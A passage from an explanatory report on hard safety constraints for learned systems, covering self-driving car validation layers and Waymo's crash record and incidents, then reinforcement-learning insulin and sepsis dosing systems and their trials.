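A check can be hard, meaning the car never follows a path the safety layer rejects, but the layer can still wrongly accept dangerous paths. If the layer compares a measured gap with a 40 m threshold, engineers can verify the comparison and then examine the measurement. If it uses a neural network to judge whether a path is dangerous, they also need evidence about the network's mistakes.

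*Independence* should mean that the safety layer rarely fails for the same reason as the policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 trips, and the layer misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million trips. But if half of the dangerous paths arise because the perception system missed a cyclist, and the layer uses the same perception system, one gets through about every 20,000 trips, even if the layer runs on separate code.

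Waymo's description gives some reason for concern because the policy, the simulator and the critic all derive from one foundation model, which also produces signals for checking paths. Waymo says that without a good critic the policy risks "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same model may miss the same errors. Sharing a model also has advantages, since this one combines cameras, radar and laser sensors, and a weaker independent system might miss more overall. The most useful evidence would be the share of the policy's real errors that the layer catches and how often it intervenes, but Waymo gives neither figure in the two posts.

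### Aurora, Mobileye and Wayve

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, builds limits into the process that chooses a path. Urmson (2024) says in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that the company encodes firm rules, such as stopping at red lights, as *invariants* that must always hold. The system learns the rest of its driving from experts, because no simple set of rules can determine when to take a tight gap in the next lane. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that one part of the software proposes many paths and another ranks them, many times a second. The first part leaves out paths a truck cannot physically drive, and the second applies more complex requirements. The ranking uses a learned reward that scores the experts' choices highly, and people can adjust this reward by stating which of two paths they prefer.

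An invariant is a hard constraint only if the software removes every path that violates it from the ranking, such as any path that runs a red light. If the software just gives such paths a low score, the truck may still take one when the alternatives score even lower. Bagnell also points out that a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" needs a part of the system that represents the roadway.

Mobileye relies on redundancy as well as RSS. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* describes a design with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, which fails only if at least two of these subsystems fail. Braking whenever any one of three sensors triggers it would be simpler, but would roughly triple the number of unnecessary stops, which are dangerous in fast traffic.

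Wayve, a London company, is closer to pure *end-to-end* driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes replacing the usual chain of separate components with one network in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. In its slides, Wayve also advertises driving without high-definition maps. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), the system outputs more than steering commands; it also produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Engineers can inspect this map, but it comes from the driving engine itself, so it may omit objects the engine misses.

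### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Wayve argues against written rules because nobody can write them for every strange situation. Its vice president of AI told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such cases, whereas people stay safe by becoming cautious when they don't know what comes next. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Urmson predicts that developers of end-to-end systems will keep adding patches, for example to make a car stop fully at stop signs when the human drivers it learned from rolled through them. Aurora says it has built and extensively tested end-to-end systems itself.

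All these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and Wayve sells a system that it says can enter new cities without mapping them first. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system, calls it the "most advanced" but says it is hard to see how the system makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer than the other.

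The two approaches are closer than their labels suggest, because Waymo also trains its model end to end. That model still outputs readable objects and lanes, which the validation layer can check. A safe-distance rule needs a measured gap, so if a network outputs only steering and braking commands, a separate sensor must supply the gap to compare with 40 m. An end-to-end policy can therefore have a verifiable guard, but only if engineers provide the measurements that the guard needs. Wayve's argument is stronger for situations that no written rule covers, because a rule-based guard has nothing to check there.

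### Road works, police signals and school buses

RSS relies on the car's sensors to detect traffic cones, temporary signs and police activity. Its formulas apply only after the car's software has interpreted them, which is often the hardest part.

At road works, the correct route may cross a solid line or use the oncoming lane, and a guard that always enforces the line would block that route. If a learned model can suspend the rule when it detects cones, the rule is only as reliable as that model. Engineers can relax the lane rule while keeping a strict limit on collisions in force throughout.

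The duty to obey a police officer is easy to write down but hard to apply, because the car has to work out whether a wave is meant for it or for the driver behind, and whether it means "go" or "move over". Waymo gets hints in such scenes from a *vision-language model*, which uses general knowledge to interpret images. The model can also suggest turning round when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lane is clear. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control and have poor spatial reasoning, so faster software does the driving. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that Mobileye is developing a similar division, with slower reasoning about context above its fast safety decisions.

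The rule for school buses is simple but difficult to apply. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and Waymo's cars have broken this rule in service. States differ on details, such as whether oncoming traffic on a divided road must stop. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up the relevant law and uses a language model to advise the planner to stop. Any such system has to recognise the lights and find the local law early enough for the car to stop. A car at 20 m/s that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 60 m.

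## What the road record shows about automated driving

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
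|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The last column gives Poisson intervals for the implied numbers of Waymo crashes, about 3, 183 and 80. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own. They account for chance variation in the crash counts but not for errors in the comparison.

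The human rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The human and Waymo rates both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, two vehicles have crashed, and counting that as one crash would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are. Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries, because the police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

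The newest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. A team led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked Waymo's record with a different method. Companies that run driverless cars had to tell the federal government about even tiny scrapes, which human drivers often don't report. So Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. After excluding incidents that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control,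 they classed 22 percent of the remaining 736 as reportable or possibly reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Waymo had 14 crashes with known injuries, a rate 81 percent lower than the human one (interval, 68 to 89 percent).

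The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a reportable crash, which biases the result against Waymo. Their classification seems reasonable, because the federal data list police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes they called reportable and only 16 percent of those they called unreportable.

Doyeon Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examines the kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which requires no mileage figures. In more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could produce a similar pattern by causing more drivers to hit driverless cars from behind. However, Waymo's cars were also rear-ended less often per mile than human-driven cars in the IIHS data, although the interval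 for that difference just includes zero.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. By the earlier rule-of-three calculation, even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 294 million miles to show that its death rate is below the national rate. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, a difference that chance could explain. It publishes no crash comparison for freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

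### Objections to the comparison

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low a bar. Waymo replies that the comparison measures the effect of its cars on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance records allow a somewhat stricter comparison. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, but the human drivers in this comparison still include drunk ones.

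Professional drivers would be another useful baseline. A July 2026 Hunter College report, announced in Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, suggested that robotaxis might have more serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. According to Nessen (2026), its researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo also says that no suitable public data exist for taxis, so the comparison remains unresolved.

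The choice of area can matter even more than the choice of driver. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. The IIHS figure does not correct for unreported crashes and covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was still about 76 percent below the IIHS figure, but this result is based on only five Waymo crashes. For all reportable crashes in the city, Waymo's rate was 35 percent lower.

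Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they carry nobody who could be hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no one inside. In Jang's data, 44 percent of crashes with an occupied driverless car caused an injury, compared with 28 percent of all driverless-car crashes. If every Waymo had been occupied, the 81 percent reduction in the IIHS study might therefore have been closer to 70 percent. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag figures show a similarly large reduction. This suggests that empty seats explain only a modest part of the result.

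Another objection is that the 271 million miles combine many software versions, so a serious fault in the newest one could be hard to see in the total. Waymo replies that studies of other safety technologies also pool versions, that recent miles make up a growing share of its total, and that it reviews each release before use. But to show with 95 percent confidence that a new version causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take more than a month at 3 million miles a week.

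Crash rates per mile also leave out some harms. To match the police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its own car, so a collision between two other cars swerving around a stopped Waymo would not be counted. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds the example of automated cars blocking fire trucks, which may delay a rescue without causing a crash.

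Robotaxis may also add traffic. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel its safety gains. If its cars replaced only human-driven trips, the break-even point would be higher, since a car with 82 percent fewer injury crashes could drive 5.6 miles for every mile it replaced without increasing injury crashes. But some trips would replace public transport, which Streetsblog NYC (2026) says is 95 percent safer than cars. If this figure is comparable with Waymo's, a passenger who switches from a train to a robotaxi takes on more than three times the risk.

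A good record in some cities may not carry over to others. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, which is some evidence that its record does carry over. However, none of the five cities in the comparison gets much snow. The results also do not apply to other companies, most of which do not publish their driverless mileage.

### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

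On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the vehicles behind them, usually to clear the road ahead. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

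On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both of the company's driverless permits, one for its public service and one for testing. The DMV found that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment.

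The order became public on November 17. Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California has no authority there. It continued to serve surface streets and to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reported on November 18 that the DMV had given no timeline.

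Waymo had already paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the service later in the year. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV said the Route 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The incident is strong evidence that the earlier fix was incomplete, but it does not show whether the fix reduced these entries, because the number of closed work zones the cars encountered before and after the fix is not public.

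Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" and said that they caused no injuries or collisions. The failures of three cars at one closure may well have the same cause, such as an unusual arrangement of cones, so they count for less than three independent failures. But a shared cause also makes the fault more worrying, because every car with the same software might make the same mistake at that site.

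### School buses

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from the car.

Most of the known cases come from Austin, where cameras on school buses record vehicles that pass illegally. In a letter of November 20, 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year in August. Five happened in November, after Waymo had said a software update would solve the problem. There were 14 violations in about 11 weeks before the update and five in less than three weeks after it, so the counts show no improvement.

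In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The cars did not have to go to a garage for the fix, and Waymo said the whole fleet had received it by November 17. The district reported more violations after that date, and its total had passed 20 by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

These numbers show that Waymo's cars still broke the rule after the recall, but not how often. Calculating a violation rate would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars met, including those they stopped for. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally, would show whether Waymo does better or worse.

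### How the constraints failed

The earlier distinction between an uncovered hazard, a broken constraint and a wrong estimate helps show what investigators still need to find out. Public facts rule out some explanations but do not settle any of the three cases.

| Case | Possible failures | What public facts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes on US 101 | Wrong estimate or broken constraint | Waymo knew about the hazard after the May pause, and Potter links the earlier recall to detecting construction zones |
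| Traffic break on I-280 | Uncovered hazard, wrong estimate or broken constraint | The car may have had no rule for a traffic break, or may not have recognised one |
| School buses | Wrong estimate or broken constraint | Waymo's account of the Atlanta case points to a wrong estimate, but Austin's cases may have other causes |

Investigators could answer most of these questions from the cars' logs. If the software had marked the lanes on Route 101 as closed and the car still chose a path through them, it broke the constraint, but if the software had marked them as open, its estimate was wrong. For the traffic break, investigators would also need to know whether the written rules covered slow-moving police cars that block several lanes.

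The remedy depends on what information Waymo's validation layer had in each of these cases and whether it tried to intervene, but the public accounts include neither detail. A validation layer that uses the same mistaken map of open lanes as the driving policy cannot block a path based on that error.

### Why the average can hide a broken rule

Waymo's record in Austin shows that a fleet can have a low injury rate and still repeatedly break a specific rule. Its cars drove about 21 million miles there and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with an expected 68 for human drivers. If they illegally passed 20 school buses, and each pass had a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a child, the passes would add only 0.2 expected injury crashes. This invented risk would alarm parents, but the overall reduction would stay at about 84 percent.

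An injury rate behaves like a limit on expected cost, so fewer crashes at junctions can offset more danger near school buses. The duty to stop for a school bus is a hard constraint, so safer driving elsewhere cannot make up for a violation. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not measure the risk to workers in a closed freeway lane at all.

Rare faults also appear more often as a fleet grows. Suppose a fault occurs once every 10 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. The fault would occur about once every two years in a fleet of 100 cars and about 15 times a year in a fleet of 3,000. Koopman, a safety engineer who also worked on the braking calculations discussed earlier, expects new problems of this kind with every tenfold increase in fleet size (*Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*).

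In a separate exchange with a reader, Koopman predicts that the public will compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time. He accepts that this may not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* similarly argues that a safe driver avoids reckless behaviour even when it causes no crash. The opposing argument is that restricting a fleet with far fewer injuries could send passengers back to more dangerous human drivers. This concern is serious on surface streets, where the evidence for Waymo's safety is strong. On freeways, nobody has published the crash rates needed to tell whether the restriction prevents more injuries than it causes.

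### What earns the credit

Even where Waymo's cars are clearly safer, their record does not show how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning. The cars also depend on their sensors, detailed maps and the validation layer, and Waymo uses expert judgement as well as test results to decide when a new version is ready. In unusual situations, a car can request help from a remote worker. The cars also follow speed limits and have no drunk drivers, which would prevent some crashes however their driving policy was trained.

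Older results give another reason not to infer a particular training method from a low crash rate alone. Teoh and colleagues note that a 2017 IIHS study found a crash rate 64 percent lower than that of human drivers for Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. Their new study found a similar reduction, 68 percent, although the technology has changed a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the early cars had human test drivers who could take over, while the newer ones drove alone and in harder places.

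The same caution applies to failures. If a car enters a closed lane because its sensors or maps are wrong, a better-trained policy may make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning could also be at fault, for example if the reward gave too much weight to progress. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

A direct test would compare two groups of cars that differed only in how engineers had trained the policy, assigned at random to the same streets. If one group had Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had a rate 20 percent lower, each group would need to drive about 530 million miles for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice the distance Waymo's driverless fleet had covered by June 2026.

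## Treatment limits and the clinical trials

Hospitals can randomly assign patients to a learned dosing system or ordinary care, so direct comparisons are far more practical in medicine than in driving. The trials so far are small, and in the hospital trials a doctor had to approve the recommended doses. Much of the other evidence comes from records of past patients.

### Writing limits on treatment

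The simplest clinical constraint is a cap on the dose. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It chooses doses from 1 to 40, apparently in units of insulin, so no error in training can make it recommend more than 40. Software can check this cap without any data about the patient. But the cap is loose because it is the same for every patient, and 40 units may be routine for one and dangerous for another.

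A cap on the change in dose is more specific to the patient. Wang and colleagues compared their system with standard rules for adjusting insulin. One rule, for premixed insulin, adds 6 units when glucose is 10 mmol/L or higher and removes 2 units when it is below 4.4. Adding 6 units is a 50 percent increase for a patient on 12 units but a 10 percent increase for a patient on 60. Another rule raises or lowers long-acting insulin by 20 percent a day, so the change in units grows with the dose.

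A target range for glucose or blood pressure is harder to enforce because the software has to predict the effect of each dose. RL-DITR has a target glucose range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L and includes a learned patient model that predicts glucose up to a day ahead. The model's average error was 2.13 mmol/L on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A safety check that allowed for that error in either direction could accept only predictions between about 6.0 and 7.9 mmol/L, and glucose could still leave the target range when the error was larger. Wang and colleagues instead built the range into the reward. Any glucose below 3.9 mmol/L gets the lowest possible score, so training penalizes a mild low of 3.8 as heavily as a life-threatening 2.0.

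Other rules forbid a treatment for patients in a particular condition. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four such rules for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. It also reports how often clinicians in the MIMIC-III records broke each rule. The table gives blood pressure as mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat.

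| Forbidden treatment | Patient's condition | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure at most 55 mmHg and low pressure in the central veins | 54% |
| More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | Blood pressure at least 75 mmHg, over 10 litres of fluid already retained, high pressure in the central veins | 37% |

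Festor and colleagues enforced the rules with a penalty of 30 points, which they chose by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians chose a forbidden treatment 21,489 times, the original AI Clinician 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times. The penalty removed only about 6 percent of the system's forbidden choices. A filter could have removed all of them, because each rule uses only recorded measurements and the proposed dose.

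It is less clear that a filter should block choices that break these rules. If clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, either they often made a dangerous mistake or the rule covers many patients who did not need treatment. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and note that some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high pressure. A filter that prompts a doctor to confirm the choice would suit these rules better than one that blocks it.

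A broader kind of limit keeps the policy close to what clinicians did for similar patients. RL-DITR does this softly, by penalising differences from the recorded dose during training. A stricter version would remove any treatment that fewer than, say, 20 similar patients had received. This guards against the unrealistic values that offline training can assign to rare treatments. But it also prevents the policy from finding a better treatment that doctors seldom use, and preserves any mistake that most of them make.

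### One insulin cap and two patients

Suppose two patients each take 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, and each extra unit lowers their morning glucose by 0.25 mmol/L. A guard limits any dose increase to 20 percent a day.

The first patient's glucose is 6 mmol/L, but sugar on her finger makes the meter read 16. The policy therefore proposes 40 units of insulin, 20 more than she needs. The extra units would lower her glucose by 5, to 1 mmol/L, which could kill her. The guard limits the dose to 24 units, so her glucose falls only to 5, and the next morning's reading will probably show the error.

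The second patient has started taking a steroid, which raises glucose, and his reading of 15 is correct. He needs 40 units to bring his glucose down to 10. Under the cap, he gets 24, 28.8, 34.6 and 41.5 units on successive days, and his morning glucose falls to 14, 12.8, 11.4 and 9.6. The cap that protected the first patient therefore keeps this one above the target range for three extra days.

A single meter reading is not enough to distinguish the two patients, but a second finger-prick is. A better rule might allow a larger dose increase after a repeat reading or a doctor's confirmation. Decreases need a separate limit, because a large cut in insulin is often the right response to low glucose. The rule for premixed insulin removes only 2 units however low the reading, so it would make a dangerous hard limit. Training data can also leave out patients like the second one. Wang and colleagues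 excluded people taking this kind of steroid from their records, so RL-DITR never learned how to treat them.

### Why a measurement in range may not save lives

In the NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, doctors randomly assigned about 6,100 intensive-care patients to a strict or a looser blood glucose target. The strict target lowered glucose, but 27.5 percent of patients given that target died within 90 days, compared with 24.9 percent of the others. Severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose, affected 6.8 percent of patients under the strict target and 0.5 percent under the looser one.

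A drug can correct a measurement without treating the disease. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure in sepsis but do not treat its underlying causes. Vasopressors can also do harm that a blood pressure reading does not show. They narrow blood vessels, so they can bring blood pressure into range while reducing the flow to the fingers or the gut.

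The share of time in range also does not measure how far a patient's glucose strays outside the range. A patient in range for 95 percent of the day is out of range for 72 minutes. Slightly high glucose for that long probably does negligible harm, but glucose below 2 mmol/L could damage the brain. Insulin trials therefore report low readings separately.

### The insulin trials

The strongest hospital evidence comes from a randomised trial of an insulin dosing system called iNCDSS, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China. For five days, one group received doses that the system recommended and a doctor reviewed. Endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses for the other group.

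Glucose was in range 76.4 percent of the time with iNCDSS and 73.6 percent with the endocrinologists, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95 percent interval, −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the system non-inferior if the interval ruled out a deficit of 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The trial met that standard, which shows that the system was not much worse than senior doctors at controlling glucose over five days, but not that it was better.

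iNCDSS does not appear to use reinforcement learning. The trial report names no algorithm and cites an earlier study for the system's development. That study, *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), trained several models on 38,406 insulin records and got the best results from XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees. A program trained to predict doctors' doses should perform about as well as doctors, which is what the trial found. iNCDSS is easy to confuse with RL-DITR because overlapping teams at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai worked on both.

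RL-DITR uses reinforcement learning, but its trial had only 16 patients and no control group. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours, over treatment lasting up to five days. In their sample size calculation, Wang and colleagues had assumed that doctors adjusting insulin themselves would achieve the same drop of 2.5 mmol/L. In Chen and colleagues' uncontrolled study of iNCDSS, glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over about a week. Patients admitted to hospital for poor glucose control get regular meals and close attention, so their glucose would probably have fallen under any competent care.

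| | iNCDSS | RL-DITR |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Supervised, according to the earlier study | Reinforcement learning combined with supervised learning |
| Trial design | Randomised, 149 patients | Single group, 16 patients |
| Time in range | 76.4%, against 73.6% with endocrinologists | 61.4% on the first day, 85.5% on the last |
| Low glucose | 3.3% of the time between 3.0 and 3.9 mmol/L, against 3.1% | 1.2% of the time below 3.9 mmol/L on the first day, 1.3% on the last |
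| Severe hypoglycaemia | None in either group | None |
| Recommendations adopted | 98.9% (752 of 760) | 90.2% |

Both trials defined severe hypoglycaemia as glucose below about 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed help. No cases occurred among the 16 patients in one trial or the 75 in the other trial's iNCDSS group, but the true risk per stay could still be as high as 17 percent and 4 percent, respectively. Ying and colleagues also found no significant difference between groups in how many patients had readings below 3.0 mmol/L.

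The safeguards in these trials relied mostly on people. Doctors reviewed the iNCDSS doses on their morning rounds and confirmed the RL-DITR doses twice a day, and could reject any of them. The trials excluded pregnant women, patients with acute complications of diabetes and those awaiting surgery. Before the software made any recommendation, Ying and colleagues also stopped patients' sulfonylureas, diabetes drugs that can themselves cause low glucose and would have been risky to combine with the recommended doses.

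The best evidence that RL-DITR recommends sensible doses comes from an earlier test, in which three specialists reviewed treatment plans without knowing who had written them. The system's doses differed from the specialists' own by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. This supports using the system for advice but does not show what would happen to patients if nobody checked its doses.

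In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched medical databases up to July 24, 2026 and found seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025. None found more severe hypoglycaemia with AI assistance. The trials were generally small and short, and tested very different systems, including dose calculators, conversational programs and automated pumps.

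### Automated insulin pumps

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor, typically every five minutes, and adjusts the insulin flow without a doctor approving each dose. The main commercial systems use conventional control methods, not reinforcement learning. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX use model predictive control. Tandem's Control-IQ adjusts insulin using a forecast of glucose 30 minutes ahead.

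These systems rely heavily on a rule that suspends insulin when glucose is low or falling. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so a pump that waits until glucose reaches 3.9 mmol/L may stop too late, like the filling-tank controller described earlier. Control-IQ stops background insulin when it forecasts glucose below 3.9 mmol/L. But a long suspension is dangerous too, because without insulin, people with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. An earlier Medtronic pump therefore stopped insulin for at most two hours at a time.

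Randomised trials have tested both designs. The ASPIRE In-Home trial, published in 2013, compared the Medtronic suspension rule with the same kind of pump without it in 247 people over three months. The rule reduced a combined measure of the depth and length of night-time lows by about 38 percent, without a significant rise in long-term average glucose. In a six-month trial of Control-IQ in 2019, with 168 participants, time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the automated system than with an ordinary sensor and pump, and people spent less time below 3.9 mmol/L. The ASPIRE trial isolated the effect of the suspension rule, but the Control-IQ trial tested the whole system, so its results do not show how much each limit contributed.

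Neural networks are beginning to appear in experimental pumps. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a one-week test in six adults of AIDANET, in which a small network replaces a predictive controller. When researchers compared the two on past data, 99 percent of the network's small doses differed from the controller's by less than about 0.03 units. None differed when glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L. Engineers can check a network that imitates a tested controller by comparing the two on as many recorded readings as they like. They can't check a reinforcement-learning policy this way if it is meant to improve on every existing controller, because there is no controller whose doses it should match.

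### The AI Clinician and its critics

The evidence for reinforcement learning in sepsis treatment is mostly retrospective. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known system, the AI Clinician. It sorts each four-hour period of a patient's record into one of 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its original reward depended on whether the patient survived. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy would have recommended.

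That pattern might mean that the policy is good, or that doctors and the policy agree most often on easier cases. Jeter and colleagues found that, in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians in most of 500 repetitions of the analysis. They attribute this to the importance-sampling estimate. If doctors treat the sickest patients vigorously and some die anyway, a policy that recommends no treatment does not match those records, so those deaths barely lower its score.

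The four-hour steps can also mislead the program. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, and the program could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. This result is weaker evidence against the original system, because they could not obtain its code and used different patients and one-hour time steps. Festor and colleagues, who included some of the AI Clinician's developers, later found that the original system left very low blood pressure untreated less often than clinicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published more details of their method in *Understanding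 the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Some disagreement between versions is expected. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that changing the inputs, time step, reward or random seed can significantly change a learned sepsis policy.

FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a small Imperial College London observational study of the AI Clinician at the bedside, with 15 planned patients at two sites and intensive-care doctors as evaluators. Such a study can show whether the software works with live hospital data and whether doctors find its advice sensible, but not whether the advice saves lives.

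### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides each hour only whether to start vasopressin or wait. The policy does not set the dose, so it cannot recommend an excessive one.

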